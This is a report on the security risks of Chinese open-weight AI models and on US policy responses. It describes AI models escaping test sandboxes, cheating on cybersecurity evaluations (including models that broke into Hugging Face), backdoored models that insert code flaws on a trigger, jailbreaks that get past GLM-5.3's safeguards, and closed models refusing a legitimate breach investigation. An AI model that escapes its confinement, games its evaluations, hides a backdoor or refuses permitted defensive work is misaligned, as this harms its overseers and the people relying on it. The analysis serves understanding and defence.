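However, a model that stops refusing questions can still give slanted answers. It might agree to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and then repeat the official account, or leave out facts that its training data never contained. CAISI's published scores cover the models as their developers released them, so they don't show how much slant remains after retraining. To measure that, a company would have to ask the model the same questions before and after retraining, in every language its customers use.

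### Code that gets worse when the user changes

All language models sometimes write insecure code. A concern more specific to Chinese models is that political wording in a prompt can make their code worse, even when the task has nothing to do with politics.

In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment on DeepSeek's best model. According to FDD (2025), the model normally wrote code about as secure as its closest Western competitor's, but its code was much less secure when prompts included phrases that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Lohn says it wrote more vulnerable code when it was supposedly working for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

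*What's in America's Code?*, a broader May 2026 study by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with four Chinese models. For each coding task, the testers changed only the description of the user, for example by adding that the code was "for a United States federal agency". They then counted the security flaws in the code.

| Model | Change in flaws when the user was a US government agency |
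|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 130% more |
| MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5% to 20% more |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% fewer |

These results support caution about Qwen3-Coder more than about Chinese models in general. According to Help Net Security, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, lower than Claude's. Booz Allen tested only one American model, so it can't show that American models as a group behave differently. Because of refusals, it scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs for flaws. If a model refused some kinds of request more than others, the scored code may not be typical of its work.

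Booz Allen has an interest in the result because it sells AI evaluation services and wants the government to block Chinese models from its systems by default. But the firm says in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

One example suggests a less sinister explanation: a conflict between an ordinary safety rule and the user's request may have been enough to spoil the code. When the testers asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model cited a rule against helping with military work in its written reasoning. That rule covers military work in general and doesn't mention China. The model wrote the code anyway, and the program tried to load six software libraries that did not exist.

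The models also refused some tasks. Booz Allen asked for tools that would help US agencies with matters sensitive to Beijing, and for equivalent tools aimed at Russia. It writes that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude. A refusal is inconvenient but easier to notice than insecure code, which can go into a product without anyone knowing.

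Booz Allen warns that companies often test each kind of prompt only once and so learn very little. Suppose a model writes flawed code 20% of the time for an ordinary user and 30% of the time for a government user. If a company runs the prompt once for each user, it has a 62% chance of seeing no difference and a 14% chance of seeing the government user get the better code. The company would need about 300 runs for each user to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

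This problem supports part of Finding 5 in the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China. The committees say that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they cite research on politically sensitive prompts and insecure code, along with evidence about hacking ability. The research on code shows that a routine test could miss a problem, but not that the models are becoming less secure. GLM-5.2's hijacking results suggest that at least one weakness has shrunk.

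### Could a model contain a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless the user mentions a certain defence contractor.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can be trained to have a hidden backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

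A tester who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of guessing it. If it is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. Looking inside the model is more promising. Anthropic researchers later found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could show when one of these backdoors was about to act. But they had planted the backdoors themselves, so the method might not work against a developer who was trying to evade it.

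Open weights make a backdoor somewhat riskier to plant, because anyone can inspect a downloaded copy for as long as they like. A customer of a Chinese API can't inspect the model it is served, and the developer could serve an altered model only to selected customers.

In the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results, certain words lead to worse code, which looks a little like a backdoor. But the effect is an average across many attempts, and a saboteur would presumably want something more dependable. Political training could cause the effect by accident. Booz Allen says the models it tested did not put backdoors in the code they wrote, but that doesn't establish whether the models themselves contain hidden triggers.

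Models from non-Chinese developers could also contain backdoors. Lohn says Beijing's AI rules reflect a fear that foreign developers could trigger hidden behaviour in their models. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. That is a reason to worry more about Chinese models, but it isn't evidence that any of them contains a backdoor.

### What Frontier Security found in Kimi K3

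In August 2026 the American startup Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside information, during a cybersecurity test (The Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*). Frontier warned that other models with strong reasoning could probably find the same shortcut. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that K3 reached the public internet while Frontier was testing its defensive skills.

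Frontier did not allege a backdoor, and it clarified that K3 had not used an unknown software flaw to escape. The sandbox was misconfigured, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, still partly blamed the model because it exploited the error instead of doing the task as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, which makes the testing software, replied that Frontier's configuration choices had caused the escape, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (2026).

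Both could be right, since a faulty setup could have left an opening that K3 then used to escape. But American models do this too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. One escape isn't enough to tell whether K3 cheats more often than they do. A company should assume that any capable agent may use whatever access it has, including access it was given by mistake.

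In their article on the "chilling effect" of American warnings, Gao and Huang list the Frontier claim among stories that tie Chinese models to security fears. They also cite a July Axios report that officials were discussing a push to highlight possible backdoors. That report is a good reason to be sceptical of American claims about backdoors, but it doesn't refute the measurements, some of which favour Chinese models.

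### What companies can do, and where it falls short

American hosting, which Airbnb and GitHub use, does nothing to prevent hijacking. The most dependable protection is to limit what an agent can do. An agent that reads messages from strangers does not need access to the whole customer database, and the company can require a person to approve any payment or outgoing file. These limits work with any developer's model, but they make the agent less useful. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may also stop reading them.

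Code written by Chinese models needs stronger checks than many companies use. Booz Allen found that flawed code from these models often passed standard code review and automatic scanners but failed when testers attacked the finished software. Such testing takes time and skilled staff, which reduces the saving from a cheap model. Companies also have to repeat it after each model update or round of fine-tuning, because either can change how the model behaves.

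Small companies can't do all this for every model. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and set testing practices for cloud providers that host models from untrusted developers. In June, CNAS counted only three such assessments, all published weeks or months after the models came out. According to Smalley, the House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A buyer could use it to learn that a coding assistant contains Qwen, but would still need test results to judge whether that version is safe for the job.

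## Do published weights give attackers dangerous abilities?

Published weights give attackers hacking abilities that no developer can monitor or withdraw, and those abilities grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, the best Chinese open-weight models failed to build any complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer) in a standard test. By September, one of them could build exploits without help. But in the best-documented breach that autumn, the attacker seems to have rented access to the main model, so open weights may have mattered less there than the tests suggest.

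### A risk to people who never use the model

A company can avoid hijacked agents or slanted answers by choosing a different model, but that doesn't protect it from attackers who use open-weight models. A bank whose staff use only Claude can still lose its customers' data to someone running GLM-5.3.

The developer of a closed model controls access to it, so the developer can scan requests for signs of an attack, ban an account, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. On a downloaded copy, the only protection left is the model's training to refuse, and the House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove that for a few thousand dollars in computing. The same would be true of an American open-weight model with the same abilities.

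### Two government tests in July

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. The institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

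A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. The upper end of the range therefore describes GLM-5.2's lag, and V4 Pro was further behind on this test.

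The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it was shrinking. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made an unusually large jump in April.

Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra attempts wouldn't help much if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

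On July 23 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. GLM-5.2 never reached it either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

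The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. That is plausible, because American models often refuse to write exploits, which would leave a developer few examples to copy.

On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, versus 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts have no consequences. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

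K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less hacking help from those models than the testers did.

### What changed with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai specifically trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai called the resulting abilities "emergent", although that word usually describes skills that developers didn't aim for.

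GLM-5.3 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, by Z.ai's own figures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Z.ai's ExploitBench score, which is 2.3 times what the British and American testers measured for GLM-5.2.

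Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead use permanent controls and make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic is evidently the unnamed "American frontier AI developer" in the House committees' November report.

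The House committees call GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview comparable at building exploits. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, uses the more cautious "nears". Either level would be high. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the government tests are useful support for its finding. They confirm that GLM-5.3 improved a great deal and led the open models, but that lead doesn't establish that it equals Mythos Preview.

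The July and September findings seem to conflict partly because the testers used different models for comparison. AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the newest closed models, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April. If Anthropic is right, an open-weight model took four to five months to match the April model's jump in ability, which is within the range AISI had measured for earlier models.

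GLM-5.3 also improved at longer attacks. The AI security company Irregular tests models on scenarios in which each stage depends on the one before. In July, GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but completed no scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. It refused none of the 13. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

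| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 54.4%, by Z.ai's count | 78.0% for Mythos 5, by Z.ai's count |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | – | 28.5 |
| Irregular's attack scenarios completed | None | – | 3 of 13 | – |

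Scores for finding flaws deserve more caution. The firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. Sometimes this only confirmed what the model had already found, but a model that has memorized the original program can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. A high score on known flaws, like those in CyberGym, may therefore overstate how well a model finds new ones. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

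### The South Korean breaches

In late September and early October, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

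The security company CrowdStrike found servers that the attacker had used and published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker ran ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. ARTEX automates searching for flaws and planning an attack but relies on a language model to make decisions.

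The attacker's main model was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

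The House committees call the South Korean bank hacks an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, but it is unclear whether the hacks depended on published weights. CrowdStrike, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), believes the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller's API. Unless the reseller was running its own copy of the model, the attack would have worked the same way if DeepSeek had never published the weights. The attacker also used Grok, a closed American model, so closed access alone did not prevent misuse.

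It is also hard to tell how much any model contributed. Scanning software can check thousands of systems for known flaws without AI. Someone then has to read the results, choose a target, write the attack and work out what to do when it fails. An AI agent can do much of this, so one person can attack several banks at once. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now made hacking easy even for people without specialised skills. But this attacker had asked Claude to draft a security researcher's résumé, so may not have been a beginner.

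The banks' defences were part of the problem. The compromised systems included a loan inquiry service for outside brokers and a mobile system for employees. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, describes intense scrutiny of the industry's outdated protection. A skilled person with ordinary tools might have got into the same systems more slowly. To measure the model's contribution, investigators would have to repeat the attack without it, and nobody has published such a test. So far, the evidence that AI made the attacks faster and broader is stronger than the evidence that it made them possible.

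After the cyberattacks, demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*).

### A spying campaign with the same tools

In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a China-linked group that also used ARTEX and DeepSeek together, along with another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). It used one server to attack targets in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike is the only source for these findings. Groups like this have long had skilled hackers, so AI probably helped them mainly by letting them attack more targets at once.

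Stricter rules on publishing weights would not stop attackers from going through resellers, as the South Korean hacker probably did. Better defences help however an attacker gets access to a model. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

### What defenders gain

In July, Hugging Face, an American company, defended itself with a Chinese model because American models would not help. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its own models with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

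To investigate, Hugging Face had to give a model the attackers' real commands and malicious code. The closed models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Its agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the login details the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days, and none of its sensitive data left its servers.

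Researchers have a similar problem. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some closed developers give special access to people who study defence. She said academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Defenders can also use models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, and it offers to scan such projects for their maintainers. But an attacker with the same weights can run the same search, so defenders benefit only if they find and fix a flaw first.

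A closed model can give defenders a head start. Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview before any comparable model was widely available, and by Anthropic's count they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Other organisations had to wait. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models, which reduces both the benefit to defenders and the extra danger from attackers.

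The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for having capable open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous version. GLM-5.2 was good enough to investigate the breach, yet it failed to build a complete exploit in 41 tries. A defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous may need GLM-5.3's extra ability, but someone reading attack logs probably doesn't. American developers could also meet part of the need by verifying incident responders and relaxing safeguards for them, although a company that can't send its data elsewhere would still want the weights.

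### Would an American model be any safer?

AISI bases its case for caution on the effects of publishing weights and doesn't mention the developer's nationality. A hacker could do the same things with GLM-5.3's weights if an American company had published them. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, it might reduce its own risks, but a hacker who already had a copy of GLM-5.3 could still use it.

A developer's nationality does affect who decides whether to publish its next model. Washington can pressure an American developer before release, as it did with Anthropic's closed models in June, but it has much less influence over Z.ai. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. This gives reason to doubt that the United States can solve the problem alone, but releasing a dangerous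 model could still do harm.

Foerster says much of the danger lies in the programs that turn a model into an agent and let it access files and run code. One such program, ARTEX, is open source, and the attackers who used it chose models from more than one developer. A rule that covered only model weights would leave ARTEX available for use with whichever model was cheapest or least closely monitored.

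## What has Washington considered, and what has it done?

By early December 2026, Washington had kept some Chinese open-weight models off government systems, tightened controls on the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and publicly accused those developers of copying. It had not stopped private American companies from using the models. Officials had discussed tougher measures since 2025, but the administration had dropped or delayed most of them, partly to protect innovation and partly to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

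| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai on the Entity List | January 2025 | In force | Anyone exporting American technology to Z.ai |
| Ban on DeepSeek's models at the Pentagon | December 2025 | In force | The Defense Department |
| Review of new models before release | July 31, 2026 | In force, but voluntary | Developers of closed models that choose to take part |
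| Rule on remote access to chips | November 16, 2026 | In force | Overseas data centres and chip exporters |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Bill in Congress | Federal agencies |
| H.R. 8283, on distillation | April 2026 | Bill in Congress | Foreign developers |
| House committees' 12 recommendations | November 20, 2026 | Recommendations only | Mainly agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure |
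| Disclosure of Chinese models | Reported November 18, 2026 | Under discussion, according to anonymous sources | American companies that use the models |
| DeepSeek on the Entity List | Reported June 17, 2026 | Delayed | Anyone exporting American technology to DeepSeek |

### Four ideas dropped in 2025

In 2025, the administration considered at least four ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026). Axios relied on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions.

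- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cybersecurity office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
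- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models within the administration, based on its powers to protect American supply chains.

The proposed order would have allowed hosts such as Fireworks AI to offer Chinese models. But nobody can yet prove that a large model has no hidden flaws, so a cautious host might have stopped offering them anyway.

Axios says an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Z.ai's case suggests a weaker effect. The company has been on the list since January 2025, yet Posit began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to customers in August 2026.

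Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four ideas. By July 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, one of the main voices on that side, had left, and officials more worried about national security had become more outspoken.

Members of Congress were already asking for restrictions. The April 2025 House report on DeepSeek suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. That December, Andrew Garbarino, John Moolenaar and other Republicans urged the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other companies as Chinese military companies, which would restrict the Pentagon's ability to do business with them.

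### The House investigation and the delayed blacklist

Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, opened their joint investigation on April 29, 2026. Two weeks earlier, the select committee had published a report on Chinese chip smuggling and distillation.

In their first letters, the chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They told Anysphere that Chinese models' reported share of global AI workloads had risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Those figures probably describe traffic on OpenRouter, which reported very similar shares, rather than global use.

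By July the tone was milder. The House Committee on Homeland Security described its discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere as productive. In the letter to DoorDash, the chairmen asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive and high-risk uses, and for stronger American alternatives. They were also examining how the models reached American companies and whether the models' developers had used unauthorised distillation.

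The administration came closest to a major blacklisting in June. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### The week after Kimi K3

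Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived the push for restrictions. Neither of Axios' sources expected an outright ban, but they disagreed about the form the push would take. One described "slower and more durable" pressure through government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and campaigns aimed at American companies that used Chinese models. The other described an effort to publicise possible backdoors and encourage American open models.

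In public, the administration accused Moonshot of theft but defended open models. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation played "a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. He called large-scale, covert distillation meant to steal American technology unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when Chinese companies' conduct amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and a State Department under secretary, Jacob Helberg, made similar accusations.

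This distinction would let the government punish Moonshot for how it trained K3 without telling Airbnb to stop using Qwen. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Instead, the State Department was leading a diplomatic push to draw other governments' attention to the copying.

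On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organisations published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter concedes that releasing weights carries risks but says the right response "is not to prohibit open weights", because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

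The letter's signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted it to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures rather than broad limits on distillation. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still want Washington to restrict Chinese models.

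### The August framework

In August the White House completed a voluntary arrangement for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Developers can submit closed models to the government, which examines them on agreed security terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the arrangement's text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

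The White House did not plan to publish the framework's text. Bot Mutiny reports that, in response to a lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, the government withheld all 30 records it had found about the framework, including a seven-page version dated July 31. The public therefore knows the clause on open models only through press reports.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework depends on developers wanting good relations with the US government, and Chinese companies have less reason to want them. Hoefer said officials were separately negotiating restrictions on Chinese models.

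Others criticised the exemption itself. MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review should cover open models, including American ones from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. A review before release is arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The reported clause protects models only after release, so it would still allow such a review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, warned that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably didn't want.

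### The September advisory and summit

On September 2, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) listed the regulation of Chinese open models among the big decisions facing Washington before Xi Jinping's visit that month. Six days later, the security agencies published their advisory on distillation. It partly revived the one officials had dropped in 2025 but dealt mainly with how American developers could protect their models.

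The summit did not settle whether American companies could use Chinese models. Axios reported in September that, after the summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The dialogue and channel could help the two governments deal with an accident or a cyberattack, but they place no limits on users or developers.

### Bans on government use

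Restrictions on the government's own use of Chinese models have gone further than any on private companies. Several departments had already banned DeepSeek's models by December 2025, when Congress used the defence policy act to tell the Pentagon to keep models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off its systems.

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the restriction across the federal government. Moolenaar introduced the bill in June 2025 with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's senior Democrat. MeriTalk reports that it would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China or other foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. The bill makes exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

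Departmental bans leave gaps because they cover only the departments that adopt them. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. That use therefore does not by itself show that anybody broke a rule.

Two other bills in Congress would not ban private use. H.R. 8283, from Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, would punish foreign companies that use large-scale fraud to extract abilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Accounts differ on whether the bill is called the Deterring American AI Model "Theft" Act or "Attacks" Act. The other bill, which Congress was advancing in early September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

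### Chips, disclosure and the Shenzhen talks

The most concrete measure of the autumn was a Commerce Department rule on chips. American rules ban the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models remotely. The new rule, issued on November 16 and effective immediately, was meant to close that gap.

The Commerce Department's rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. It also requires case-by-case licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes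 Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the rule an important step. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia. Its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The affair increased pressure on the administration to be tougher.

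Washington's chip policy is still inconsistent, because President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The November rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect the weights American companies already have.

Two days after the chip rule, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Three people described the plan as a way to discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

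The plan depends on embarrassing companies that use the models, and Airbnb's response suggests it might work. Its chief executive had openly praised Qwen in 2025, but the company responded that its AI work ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and used only a few Chinese ones. The Chinese embassy said politicising trade and technology would stifle AI progress worldwide. Moolenaar welcomed the plan but said risks remained even when companies ran Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

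Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the next day. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" for AI were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". As Thorbecke reports them, neither statement covers the use of open-weight models.

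### What the House committees recommended

Garbarino and Moolenaar published their report on November 20, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, Trump had taken a notably warm tone toward China, while the chairmen warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on it. The title of the report's announcement is blunter and accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

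The 12 recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. The committees want the government to:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative, give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources, and direct agencies to use their products
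- create a standard for recording where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials for products
- evaluate Chinese models systematically
- keep Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process
- keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

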